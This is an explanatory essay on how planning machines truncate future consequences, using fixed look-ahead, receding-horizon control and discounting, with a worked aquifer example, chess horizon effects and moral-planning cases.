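# Bounded horizons and discount factors in machine evaluation of consequences

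## How a machine scores the consequences of its actions

Many machines, such as chess programs and reservoir controllers, choose their actions by comparing consequences. Each machine has a model that predicts the results of its possible actions, a way of scoring those results, and a rule for picking the action with the best score. An action's effects can continue indefinitely, so the calculation must ignore effects beyond some point or at least give distant ones very little weight. A *horizon* is the number of time steps the calculation includes. A *discount factor* is a number from 0 to 1 by which the calculation multiplies a result once for each step of delay, so that results far enough away count for very little. Both are forms of *truncation*, which is any rule that gives later consequences no weight or shrinking weight.

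Engineers mostly choose where to cut off the sum of future consequences for practical reasons, such as limiting computation. But the cutoff also determines whose gains and losses are counted, and philosophers have long argued about whether later welfare should count for less than present welfare.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model for this kind of choice is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) present it as a common framework for problems that artificial intelligence, operations research, control theory and economics had each approached differently. Suppose, for example, that a machine sets the pumping rules once a year for a farming district that depends on an aquifer.

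A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the level of the water table. An *action* is something the machine can do in that state, here either allow free pumping or restrict it. Because rainfall varies, the same action can have different results, so the model includes *transition probabilities*, the chance of each possible next state given the present state and the action. A *reward* is the number the system assigns to what happens in one step, which is a year for the aquifer but could be a few milliseconds for a robot's arm. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "restrict pumping whenever the water table is below a certain mark".

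The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes, and that a modeller can often restore it by adding information about the past to the state, which makes the model larger. For example, if the aquifer recovers more slowly after a long overdraft, the modeller can include the length of the overdraft in the state.

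The *value* of an action is the sum of the rewards that the machine can expect from the present step onwards if it takes that action now and follows some policy afterwards. "Expect" has its statistical sense, an average weighted by probability. If the machine acts as well as possible afterwards, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where r(s, a) is this year's reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the value of the best action open to the machine once it gets there. The sum runs over all possible next states. All the later years are packed into V.

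The aquifer example uses invented numbers, measured in net benefit to the district. The machine chooses once between two courses of action that each run for 60 years.

| Course | Years 1–10 | Years 11–60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump freely | +10 a year | −4 a year | −100 |
| Restrict use | +3 a year | +3 a year | +180 |

Free pumping earns the district 100 units, then empties the aquifer and loses 200, for a total of −100. Restriction never earns much in a single year, but it totals +180, which is 280 units better. The same method applies when outcomes depend on chance, though the figures change. Suppose there were a one-in-five probability that heavy rains refilled the aquifer after year 10, and that the district then earned +3 a year for the remaining 50 years. Pumping would be worth 250 if the rains came and −100 if they didn't, for a probability-weighted average of −30.

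A machine that compared only the first year's rewards would choose pumping, by 10 to 3. The Freiburg computer scientists Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel raise the same problem for moral judgement in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. A utilitarian who judged every action in isolation could never accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The evaluation therefore has to include later steps, but including them takes more computation.

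### Why the sum has to stop

If the machine can choose between two options for its rule every year for 60 years, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions, a little over a billion billion. A computer that scores a billion sequences a second would need about 36 years to finish. With a third option each year, such as a moderate quota, it would need more than a trillion years. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so a faster computer helps little.

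A planner does not have to go through the sequences one by one, so this familiar argument proves less than it seems to. The planner can start at year 60, where the value of an action is just that year's reward, and work backwards with the formula above, reusing the values it has already found. With 100 possible water levels, 60 years and two actions, it has to compute only 12,000 values, which is trivial for a computer. This method, called dynamic programming, is one reason why Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis could classify ordinary MDPs, with either finite or infinite horizons, as efficiently solvable in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987).

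A machine can feasibly evaluate consequences over a long horizon when there are few possible states and it always knows which one it is in, but real problems tend not to meet both conditions.

The number of states grows quickly as features are added to the description. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. Their description has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no features (such as whether mail is waiting or whether the robot is carrying coffee), which gives 400 states. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number, so thirty more would bring it above 400 billion. Dynamic programming that is efficient relative to the number of states is no help when there are that many.

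The other difficulty is knowing the present state. The district can't observe its aquifer directly and has readings from only a few wells. Computer scientists call this a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The machine has to work with a belief, which is a probability for each state the aquifer might be in, and update it after every reading. The survey *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains that this amounts to planning in an ordinary MDP whose states are the beliefs, of which there are infinitely many.

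Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the work of solving it grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some method solves every case of it in a number of operations that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. Theorists regard these problems as feasible. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. A problem is *complete* for NP or PSPACE if it is among the hardest in the class, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem there. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can give the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has.

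Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon. A fast general method is therefore even less likely to exist than one for the NP-complete problems, for which none has been found despite many attempts. In the same paper, they also argued that most likely no machine could act optimally with modest computing on the spot, even after unlimited computing beforehand. The problem is somewhat easier, NP-complete, for a machine with no observations, because its plan can only be a fixed list of actions, whereas a machine with sensors needs a response to every possible sensor reading.

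The problem is harder over an infinite horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, settled a question that the 1987 paper had left open. They showed that no program can always determine whether a given problem has a policy that does better than a chosen threshold, with or without discounting. They extend this result to approximate answers only where later rewards keep their full weight. Where the weights shrink steadily, the steps beyond some point add too little to matter, so a calculation truncated there can come as close to the true value as required.

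A finite horizon makes it possible to solve a planning problem that no method can solve in general, but finding the solution very probably takes far too long. Settling for a good policy instead of the best one does not necessarily make planning fast enough either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, no efficient method can guarantee a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum unless some widely held conjectures about complexity classes are false.

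These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that works well on every instance, but a particular instance may still be easy. For example, PSPACE-hardness is no obstacle for a district with two pumping rules and one reliable gauge. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the problem becomes decidable again if the planner considers only policies with a fixed amount of memory, though the best of those may fall short of the optimum. *Revelations* (2024) identifies classes of POMDP for which many questions about endless runs are decidable, but finds that slightly relaxing the restrictions makes them undecidable again.

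### When the score is a moral one

The same computational difficulties arise whatever the rewards represent, so they also affect a machine that scores outcomes morally. Lindner and colleagues studied how hard it is to check whether a finished plan is permissible under several ethical principles. Under a deontological principle, which judges acts by their own nature, the machine checks that no action in the plan is bad in itself, and this takes time proportional to the plan's length. The check is PSPACE-complete under the utilitarian principle, which permits a plan only if no state the agent could have reached has a higher utility than the plan's final state.

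Checking whether one plan is permissible is as hard as planning, because the check has to cover everything the agent might have done instead. The proof adds two prizes, worth one unit each, to any hard planning puzzle. The agent can pick up one prize at once, but can reach the other only by solving the puzzle. The plan "take the easy prize and stop" is impermissible exactly if the agent could have reached a better outcome, which it could exactly if the puzzle has a solution. So anyone who can judge this plan can also tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

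For this result, Lindner and colleagues score a plan only by its final state, so the score depends on when the plan ends. They leave it to the modeller to carry forward anything from the intermediate steps that should count. In the aquifer example, such a score would compare −4 with +3 for a 60-year plan, and +10 with +3 for a ten-year plan.

Not every analysis finds that following rules takes less computation than evaluating consequences. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, placed deontology in an equivalent complexity class to consequentialism, the family of views, including utilitarianism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, treats this result as conflicting with the finding that rules take less computation. Part of the difference may come from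 what an analysis takes as given. The Freiburg model supplies the moral value of each action in advance, and a machine that had to work out for itself whether an action counts as a lie or as harm would need much more computation.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) draws the strongest conclusion from results of this kind, that perfect moral machines are impossible. The word "perfect" matters because his analysis deals mainly with exact solutions in the worst case and does not show how far short of the ideal a decent approximation would fall. He also describes finite MDPs in general as intractable, which is too strong. With full observation and an explicit list of states, they are the efficiently solvable problems of the 1987 paper. The results do support the weaker conclusion that a machine evaluating consequences in a large, poorly observed world will almost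 always have to leave some of them out.

Designers have four usual ways to limit how much later consequences count. A fixed *look-ahead* adds up the rewards over a set number of steps and ignores the rest. A *moving window* also covers a set number of steps, but the machine carries out only the first action of its plan, then plans again over a new window of the same length. A *discount factor* counts every later step but gives each one less weight than the step before. A machine that learns by trial and error often trains on *episodes*, which are runs that end after a certain time or event, so what would have happened afterwards usually does not affect what it learns.

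### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Suppose the district's machine scores consequences only ten years ahead and recommends free pumping. A critic could object that the designers think people in year 40 matter less, or that the designers care about year 40 as much as anyone but chose a bad shortcut by stopping at ten years.

Moral philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness* from a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, for example that no alternative would have had better consequences overall. A decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. In 1971, R. Eugene Bales used the distinction to defend act-utilitarianism against the objection that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act. Someone can accept the criterion and still think that constant calculation would be a poor way of meeting it, much as a doctor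 can aim at a patient's recovery by following a checklist.

Stenseke and Balkenius built a small example in which consequences define success for a program that mostly doesn't calculate them when it decides. They gave simple programs ten simulated situations, each with several possible actions whose consequences were worth between −40 and +40. One program tried every action and then searched its records for the best one at every decision. Another did the same until it had found the best action, then stored that action as a rule and stopped calculating. Both ended up choosing the actions with the best consequences, but the rule-following program used a twentieth of the computing. This saving depends on the situations and their consequences staying the same, and on the recorded values being complete. A rule based on only ten years of aquifer data would keep selecting the pumps for as long as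 anyone used it.

On this view, a designer can reasonably use a horizon without believing that later consequences are unimportant. Stenseke suggests that consequentialism may serve better as an ideal than as a method, then asks what use a moral theory is if it cannot inform decisions. We can at least use it to evaluate methods. Over the full 60 years, the ten-year procedure leaves the district 280 units worse off, which is a reason to change it. But this evaluation requires an estimate of the consequences the procedure leaves out. The aquifer example includes one because all 60 years are invented. Designers of a real system need another source, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can make such an estimate for the distant future.

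## Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

The simplest form of truncation is a fixed look-ahead, where the designer picks a horizon of H steps, counting the present one. Computer scientists call this *depth-limited search* because they picture the possible futures as a tree that branches at every action and chance event.

The machine starts from the present state and lists every action open to it, with the possible next states. It repeats this from each of those states until it is H steps deep, then scores the end points. The score can be zero, so that nothing later counts, or a terminal value, which is a rough estimate of everything still to come. Next it passes the scores back towards the present. Where chance decides what happens, it takes the probability-weighted average, and where the machine itself decides, it takes the highest score. Each action in the present state ends up with a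 total, and the machine chooses the action with the largest. With d steps left to examine, the calculation is

V(s, d) = max [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, d − 1) ]

where the maximum is over the actions a, and V(s, 0) is the score of an end point. This is the earlier formula for the value of an action with a countdown added. In a game, the program takes the lowest score wherever the opponent moves, on the assumption that the opponent will do whatever hurts it most. Programmers call this version *minimax*.

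### The aquifer at different horizons

The district's machine compares only two courses of action, so its search comes down to two running totals.

| Horizon (years) | Pump freely | Restrict use | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | Pump |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | Pump |
| 15 | 80 | 45 | Pump |
| 19 | 64 | 57 | Pump |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 21 | 56 | 63 | Restrict |
| 60 | −100 | 180 | Restrict |

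When the horizon H is longer than 10 years, pumping is worth 100 − 4(H − 10) and restriction is worth 3H. The two are equal at H = 20. Pumping is worth more than restriction at any shorter horizon and less at any longer one.

Lengthening the horizon can make the evaluation favor the wrong option more strongly before it corrects the error. Pumping's lead grows from 7 units at one year to 70 at ten. A designer who tested the machine at one, five and ten years would find pumping further ahead each time, and might reasonably consider the question settled.

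The horizon the district needs also depends on when the harm begins. If free pumping yielded gains for m years before the aquifer ran dry, with the same yearly figures, the two courses would have equal totals after 2m years. With a larger aquifer that lasted 25 years, pumping would still be ahead after 40 years, by 190 to 120, although restriction would be better over the full 60. So to choose H, the designer has to know roughly when the damage will come, which is part of what the designer was using the search to find out.

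### Losses just past the cut-off

A fixed horizon causes another kind of error when the machine can influence when a loss occurs. The machine can then improve its score by delaying the loss until just after the last step it counts. Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example in which a program searches three *plies* deep, where a ply is one move by one player.

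White cannot save a bishop that Black's pawns are about to trap. The program considers retreating the bishop, finds that a pawn advance traps it anyway, and records the loss. It then considers pushing a central pawn first. Black's best reply is to capture that pawn, and White retreats the bishop on the third ply. The search stops there, one ply before Black's trapping move, so the program scores the line as giving up a pawn and keeping the bishop. It pushes the pawn. The bishop is no safer, and on the next turn the same calculation favors giving up a rook for a less valuable piece. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

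Chess programmers already had a partial remedy called *quiescence search*. A program that stops searching just after capturing a rook may miss that the opponent can now take its queen. A quiescence search plays out the pending captures and scores the position only once it is quiet. This doesn't save the bishop, because the trap begins with an ordinary pawn advance and the quiescence search examines only captures. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of the 1960s used another remedy, which extended the most promising line by two plies. This reveals threats one move away but misses slower ones.

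Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon did not adequately fix the problem. He suggested searching the extra moves by the same rules as the ordinary ones, or recording each threat found during the search and checking at the end points whether it was still there. Programmers later extended the search in other cases, such as after a check. But in 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect, in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes.

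Faster search has since solved many of the old examples. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, describes an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s threw away four pawns to delay the rook's capture and ended with a draw, whereas current programs find a forced checkmate in a second or two. They search far enough ahead to get past the problem in that position, which helps in chess because most threats play out within a few dozen moves.

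The aquifer machine could make the same mistake. Suppose the main canal will collapse in year 15 at a cost of 40 units, and a patch costing 10 would delay the collapse by one year. With a 15-year horizon, the machine buys the patch because it leaves out the collapse in year 16 and counts a cost of only 10, but the district ends up paying 50.

### When a deeper search chooses worse

Unlike in the cases so far, even a long horizon can lead to the wrong choice when the scores at the end points contain errors. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) showed that on infinitely many game trees, searching deeper makes the decision more and more random. Researchers call this *look-ahead pathology*.

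Suppose a program can judge the positions where its search stops only as won or lost, and has a one in ten chance of misjudging each, independently of the others. If a position is really lost and has ten available moves, all ten lose. But the program gives the position the score of its best-scoring move, so one misjudged move makes the whole position look won. The chance of at least one misjudgement is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Positions that are really won also nearly always look won. As the search covers more levels, the moves the program is choosing between increasingly receive the same score, and it has to pick among them at random.

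The calculation also suggests when to expect the problem. *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007) examined three properties of game trees together. Pathology increased with the number of moves available at each position, because more moves give more chances for a misjudgement. It decreased when the scores had finer gradations, which make ties rarer, and when related positions had similar values. Similarity matters because the example treated the positions as independent of one another. In a simulation described on the Chessprogramming wiki, Nau made the values of neighbouring positions depend strongly on one another, and the pathology could disappear.

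In practice, chess programs play better the deeper they search, but mathematical models had predicted that deeper search would make them play worse, an effect called pathology. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that a more realistic model of the scoring errors, with real-number scores, was enough to remove the pathology. I find this reassuring for chess but only mildly so for other kinds of planning. The article also discusses pathology in search by a single agent, so planners without an opponent aren't exempt, and nobody has tested most planners at as many depths as chess programs.

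### A deeper search on a fixed budget

Looking more steps ahead can also do harm when the machine runs out of computing time. In *Depth or Description?*, Sengupta (2026) studied programs that classify a case by asking questions about it. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, abstaining scores 0, and each question deducts a small amount. One question reveals only the context, which indicates where the informative features are.

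With unlimited computing, a program that looked three questions ahead scored an average of 0.0653 over 16 versions of the task, compared with 0.0280 for one that looked two ahead. Sengupta then capped each decision at 4,096 transitions, where a transition is one possible answer to one question. The program that looked two ahead still scored 0.0280, but the one that looked three ahead fell to 0.0004. On a noise-free version with seven questions and a cap of 32,768 transitions, looking two ahead classified 99.5% of cases correctly, while looking three ahead classified only 61.5% correctly.

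The fault was that when time ran out before the program had finished scoring even one first question to depth three, it discarded the partial work and used the choice from a one-step search. *Iterative deepening* fixes this by completing the depth-two search first and keeping its choice unless a completed depth-three calculation finds a better one. With this change, depth three matched depth two at the 4,096 cap on both tasks.

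At the larger cap, the gain on the noisy task depended on the order in which the program searched the questions. The context question looks nearly worthless two steps ahead, so a program that began with the questions rated best at depth two reached it last and scored 0.0399. When the program instead prioritized questions that revealed most about the underlying cause of the case, it scored 0.0611, close to the unlimited result.

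These synthetic tasks are designed so that looking ahead helps. On nine real datasets, the third step added 0.0100 on average, with an uncertainty interval from −0.0125 to 0.0324, so Sengupta found no clear benefit. He also proved that a deeper search can do worse than a shallower one even without any cap or model error. In his example, programs choose four questions, replanning after each answer. The depth-two program classifies every case correctly, while the depth-three program gets one in 29 wrong.

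### Who sets the horizon in a moral planner

Planners that apply moral theories also use fixed horizons. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) notes that most existing machine ethics systems choose the immediately preferred action, which amounts to a horizon of one. The paper's planner works on a Markov decision process with a fixed horizon and can weigh several moral theories against one another.

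Kolker and colleagues use an old dilemma as their test case. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some that he doesn't have permission to take. In the simple version, each step is an hour, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying each hour he waits. They set H = 2 because a delivery arrives after two hours, so Hal's chance of surviving by waiting is 0.4², or 16%. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

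At −10 for each death, stealing has an expected score of −5 and waiting has −8.4. Stealing would still rank higher if the delivery came after one hour, when waiting would score −6, or after three, when it would score −9.36. A theory that absolutely forbids theft rules out stealing in all these cases.

The length of each step matters more. For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues put the delivery 200 minutes away and divided the wait into 20 ten-minute steps, but kept the 60% risk of death for each step. This reduces Hal's chance of surviving the wait to about one in 90 million. With the original hourly risk, it would have been about 5%. A horizon is measured in steps, so a modeller who changes the length of a step has to recalculate the probabilities too.

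The planner gives no weight to anything after the delivery. Kolker and colleagues assume that Hal then replaces Carla's insulin, and her safety depends heavily on that assumption. In the experiments, Carla has a 10% chance of dying in each step without insulin. If the replacement came an hour, or six steps, late, she would have a 47% chance of dying during the delay, and the planner would not count that risk because it falls beyond the horizon.

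The utilitarian check used by Lindner and colleagues scores a plan by its final state and has no separate number for the horizon. The modeller lists outside events and their times, and the program extends a short plan with empty actions until the last event has happened. In their version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The trolley reaches a track at time 1 and hits whoever is there at time 2. Diverting it scores 4, and doing nothing scores −4. If the modeller left out the event at time 2, everyone would still be alive in the final state, both plans would score 6, and the utilitarian principle would permit either.

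### What a cut-off leaves out

A fixed horizon most obviously leaves out delayed harms, which begin after the last step counted. With a ten-year horizon, the aquifer machine records no loss from free pumping. Extending the horizon past the start of the harm at least brings it into the calculation.

Harm that accumulates slowly can affect the decision too little even when some of it falls within the horizon. With a 15-year horizon, the machine counts five bad years, a loss of 20 units out of an eventual 200, and still recommends pumping. Anyone checking the model would see damage in the figures and could easily assume that the machine had fully accounted for it.

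A finite sum also can't distinguish permanent damage from damage that ends just after the horizon. Suppose one aquifer recovers in year 61, while another has collapsed underground and can never refill. Over 60 years, the district loses 200 units in either case. Over 500 years, it still loses 200 from the first but 1,960 from the second. Modellers call a condition like the second aquifer's an *absorbing state*, meaning one the system cannot leave.

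An action can also close off later options without lowering any reward inside the horizon. Berliner gives a chess position in which White can advance a pawn at once and force Black to give up a knight for it. If White prepares the advance with two quiet bishop moves, Black can't stop the pawn from becoming a queen, but a three-ply search doesn't reach that far and takes the smaller gain. Similarly, the district can't draw on an empty aquifer in a drought, and the machine counts that loss only if its model includes a drought before the cut-off.

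A short horizon also hides the value of actions that create options. In another of Sengupta's tasks, the answer depends on one of two pairs of yes-or-no features, and a context question reveals which pair. Each question lowers the score by 0.03. If the program looks only two questions ahead, its best plan is to read one pair without knowing whether it is the right one, for an expected score of 0.44. Asking for the context first appears useless, because only one question would remain before the cut-off and half a pair reveals nothing about the answer. With a horizon of three, the program can ask for the context and then read the correct pair, for a score of 0.91.

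## Replanning over a moving window

A machine that plans once and then carries out the whole plan stays dependent on its first predictions. If the district's machine drew up a ten-year pumping schedule and the third year was unusually dry, the rest of the schedule would assume more water than the aquifer held. Engineers deal with this by using a moving window. The method is called *receding-horizon planning* or *model predictive control*, and it repeats a short loop:

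1. Measure the present state.
2. Work out the best sequence of actions for the next H steps.
3. Carry out the first action and discard the rest of the plan.
4. Move the window forward by one step and start again.

Richalet and colleagues introduced the method in the late 1970s to control industrial processes, as de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*.

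The loop's main attraction is that it corrects errors as they appear. Melhani, Grüne and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control*, simulated a controller that sets social restrictions and vaccination rates once a day for a country of 60 million people. If infections rise faster than the model predicted, the next day's plan starts from the actual number, whereas a policy fixed months ahead would keep following the old forecast. But replanning corrects only the starting point of each plan, so a model that consistently underestimates the growth of an epidemic will continue to do so.

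Replanning at every step takes a lot of computation, so some controllers carry out several actions before they replan. Others predict the whole window but choose only the first few actions independently, which shortens the calculation but also rules out some plans that might have been better.

### A repair that never happens

Repeated short plans don't add up to a long one, even though a machine with a five-step window will eventually examine every step of a long future as the window moves.

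Suppose a repair takes 5 points off a machine's score when it is made and adds 1 point in every later step. A window of five steps, counting the present one, includes the loss and four steps of gain, so repairing now scores 4 − 5 = −1, while not repairing scores 0. Repairing later in the window scores even lower, because fewer steps of gain remain. The machine therefore leaves the repair undone and moves the window forward, where the calculation is the same, so it never makes the repair. After 100 steps its score is 0, while a repair in the first step would have brought it to 99 − 5 = 94.

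With a window of seven steps, the machine counts six steps of benefit, and the repair scores +1. It repairs at once because each step of delay would lose one unit of benefit within the window. With a window of six steps, the two plans tie.

For a repair that costs C and brings b in each later step, the machine repairs only if

(H − 1) · b > C

which means that H has to be greater than 1 + C/b. A repair that costs 50 and brings 1 a step needs a window of at least 52 steps, and one step fewer produces a tie. The total benefit, which is unlimited here, doesn't appear in the condition at all.

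Measuring the state more often wouldn't help this machine, because its predictions are correct at every step. The error is that its score leaves out some consequences, and the score for the next plan leaves them out too.

Moving the window helps with a harm that has a fixed date, because the harm eventually falls inside it. Suppose the district's machine compared its two courses again every year over a ten-year window, and that restriction would bring +3 a year whenever it began. In year 1, pumping leads by 100 to 30. By year 6, the window holds five good years and five bad ones for pumping, and the courses tie at 30. In year 7, the machine switches to restriction. The switch comes soon enough only if the aquifer can recover from six years of free pumping.

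*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises choosing a window that includes the important consequences of the first action. It also distinguishes a receding horizon from a *shrinking* one, which keeps the same end date and so gets shorter over time. A shrinking horizon suits a task with a real deadline. If the machine in the repair example were due for scrap after five more steps, leaving it unrepaired would be the right choice. A planner with a moving five-step window leaves it unrepaired at every step, as if the scrapping were always five steps away.

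### Terminal values

A terminal value can stand in for the steps that the window leaves out. In the repair example, let v be the estimated advantage of ending the window with the repair done. The machine then repairs if

(H − 1) · b + v > C

With the five-step window, any v above 1 is enough. If the machine will run for 100 steps, the true value of v at the start is 95, so an estimate of 2 is far too low but still produces the right choice. If the machine is due for scrap after five steps, the true value is 0, and the same estimate leads it to spend 5 for a benefit of 4. An error in v, whatever its size, does harm only if it changes which action scores highest.

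With a perfect terminal value, the machine needs a window of only one step, as Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) show in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*. They also worked out how much an imperfect one can cost. Let ε be the size of the error in the estimate and γ the discount factor. Leaving aside constant factors, there are problems in which a machine that looks one step ahead does worse than the best policy by at least

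γε / (1 − γ)

while a machine that looks k steps ahead, for k greater than 1, loses at most

γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.9, the multiplier on ε is 9 for one step, about 1.4 for five steps and about 0.5 for ten. The loss can be larger than ε because the machine uses the faulty estimate again at every decision. A longer window reduces the loss because the estimate applies further in the future, where discounting shrinks it more. The result assumes the machine plans the k steps perfectly, so it doesn't cover errors in the model.

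For some systems, engineers can calculate the terminal value exactly. *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (2026) constructs a terminal cost for linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes. In a region around the target state, this terminal cost equals the cost of the infinite future. The score of a plan that ends inside that region therefore includes all future costs, and a short window works as well as an infinite one. *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves a related result for linear systems with random disturbances. When the model is exact, the controller's total cost comes exponentially close to the lowest possible over an infinite horizon. A suitable choice of either the terminal cost or the window loosens the requirements on the other.

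Outside such well-behaved systems, the designer has to guess the terminal value or have the machine learn it. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) had the machine learn it in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robot learns to reach a goal, while a safety program called a *shield* overrides any action that could lead to a collision. Older shields of this type fell back on a fixed manoeuvre such as braking, which often left the robot stuck. The new shield plans a few steps of safe movement and adds a learned terminal value for the rest of the journey.

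In the hardest test, the goal lay behind two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. Early in training, when the learned values were still poor, the robot got through the first wall but spent much of one run trying to cross the second, retreating and getting stuck before it got through. Its plans were safe throughout, but the terminal value was a poor guide to where to go next.

### Terminal constraints

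A designer who can't estimate the value of what happens after a plan ends may still be able to rule out bad end states. A *terminal constraint* allows only plans whose last state meets some condition. The district could require every ten-year plan to leave the water table at or above a safe level, which would exclude free pumping without any estimate for year 11 onwards. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends some terminal condition to guard against plans that are too greedy and drive the system into a bad state.

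If the plan must reach one exact state by its last step, a short window may force abrupt and inefficient actions. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) compared this rule with a looser one that requires the plan only to end within a set of acceptable states. The looser rule helped most when the window was short and less as the window grew.

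A requirement about the end of the plan can also fail because replanning keeps moving the end. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found this in controllers trained to reach a goal at the last step of their plan, and called it *horizon-reset procrastination*. Such a controller carries out the first part of its plan, then replans and gets a new deadline, so it often keeps approaching the goal while putting off its arrival.

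In one of their tests, a simulated robot has to push a T-shaped block into position. A standard search planner made plans covering five batches of actions. It succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every batch and in 90% when it carried out all five first. If replanning only corrected errors, doing it more often should have helped. The result is consistent with the planner's deadline resetting each time it replans, although the comparison doesn't rule out other causes. Bansal and colleagues trained their own controller to reach each goal at the same time as in the recorded data and then stay there. It succeeded in 94% of trials when it replanned after every batch (the paper's abstract gives 98%) and in 88% when it replanned after every five.

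People procrastinate in a similar way for a different reason. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) retells the economist George Akerlof's story of a man who has to post a parcel and each day decides to post it the next day, because effort now weighs more heavily with him than the same effort later. He is time-inconsistent because he keeps abandoning his plan. The machine in the repair example does follow its plans, which never include the repair.

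### What happens when the window changes

In some problems, the window's length makes almost no difference. Melhani and colleagues ran their epidemic controller for 149 days from the same starting crisis, with windows of 7, 14, 28, 35, 49 and 70 days and no terminal value. The total cost, which combined economic losses, deaths, hospital overload and vaccination effort, varied by less than 0.15%. The 7-day window did worst and the 35-day window best.

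The simulated hospitals were nearly full at the start, so even a one-week window included enough of the danger to justify a lockdown. Each plan still reopened the economy too early near its end, because costs after the last day didn't count, but the controller always replanned before reaching that part. Replanning therefore works better than carrying out a single plan of the same length, provided the cut-off distorts only the later actions, unlike in the repair example, where it distorts the first.

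This result comes from one simulated epidemic, in which the controller had an accurate model and the true number of infections. The study scored outcomes over only 149 days, so it did not measure consequences that take longer to appear.

Banerjee and colleagues compared windows of 1, 5 and 9 steps in a task with rotating walls. The one-step planner did much worse than the others. The nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one, but both eventually reached the same performance, probably because the learned terminal value had become good enough to replace the extra four steps.

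Longer windows can also reduce performance when the machine relies on forecasts. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues studied batteries that buy electricity when prices are low and sell it when they are high. Under perfect forecasts, revenue rises as the window grows, then levels off at what they call the *effective planning horizon*. Under real forecasts, which are less accurate further ahead, revenue often peaks at a shorter window and then falls, because the scheduler acts on price differences that never occur. The window at the peak is the *optimal planning horizon*, and the difference between these two horizons is the *uncertainty gap*.

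Forecast errors can greatly shorten the best planning window. For a battery that takes eight hours to charge or discharge, trading at artificial prices modelled on Estonia's balancing market, the best window was 35 hours with almost perfect forecasts. It fell to 15 hours with errors typical of day-ahead price forecasts, and to 6 hours with errors typical of the balancing market, where prices are much harder to predict.

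De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues then repeated the exercise with real prices and forecasts. Each loss in the table is the drop from revenue at the best window to the lowest revenue at any longer window they tested.

| Battery's cycle time | Best window, day-ahead | Largest loss from a longer window | Best window, balancing | Largest loss from a longer window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 0.2% | 4 hours | 6.4% |
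| 2 hours | 7 hours | 9.0% | 4 hours | 78.7% |
| 4 hours | 10 hours | 5.4% | 5 hours | 43.7% |
| 6 hours | 18 hours | 1.0% | 5 hours | 34.6% |

Slower batteries needed longer windows with day-ahead prices, because buying electricity now affects what they can sell many hours later. Forecasts of balancing prices were so poor that every battery did best with a window of four or five hours.

The exact figures deserve some caution because revenue often changes so little around the peak that the best window is hard to identify. In one artificial case the best window was 15 hours, but 9 or 10 hours earned nearly as much. The scheduler also had no terminal value, so it assigned no worth to energy left in the battery at the end of the window. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest learning a target for the final charge, which might allow a short window to earn more without relying on distant forecasts.

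## Discounting later rewards

Instead of ignoring everything beyond a window, a machine can give later rewards steadily less weight by using a discount factor, γ. The score of a plan is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

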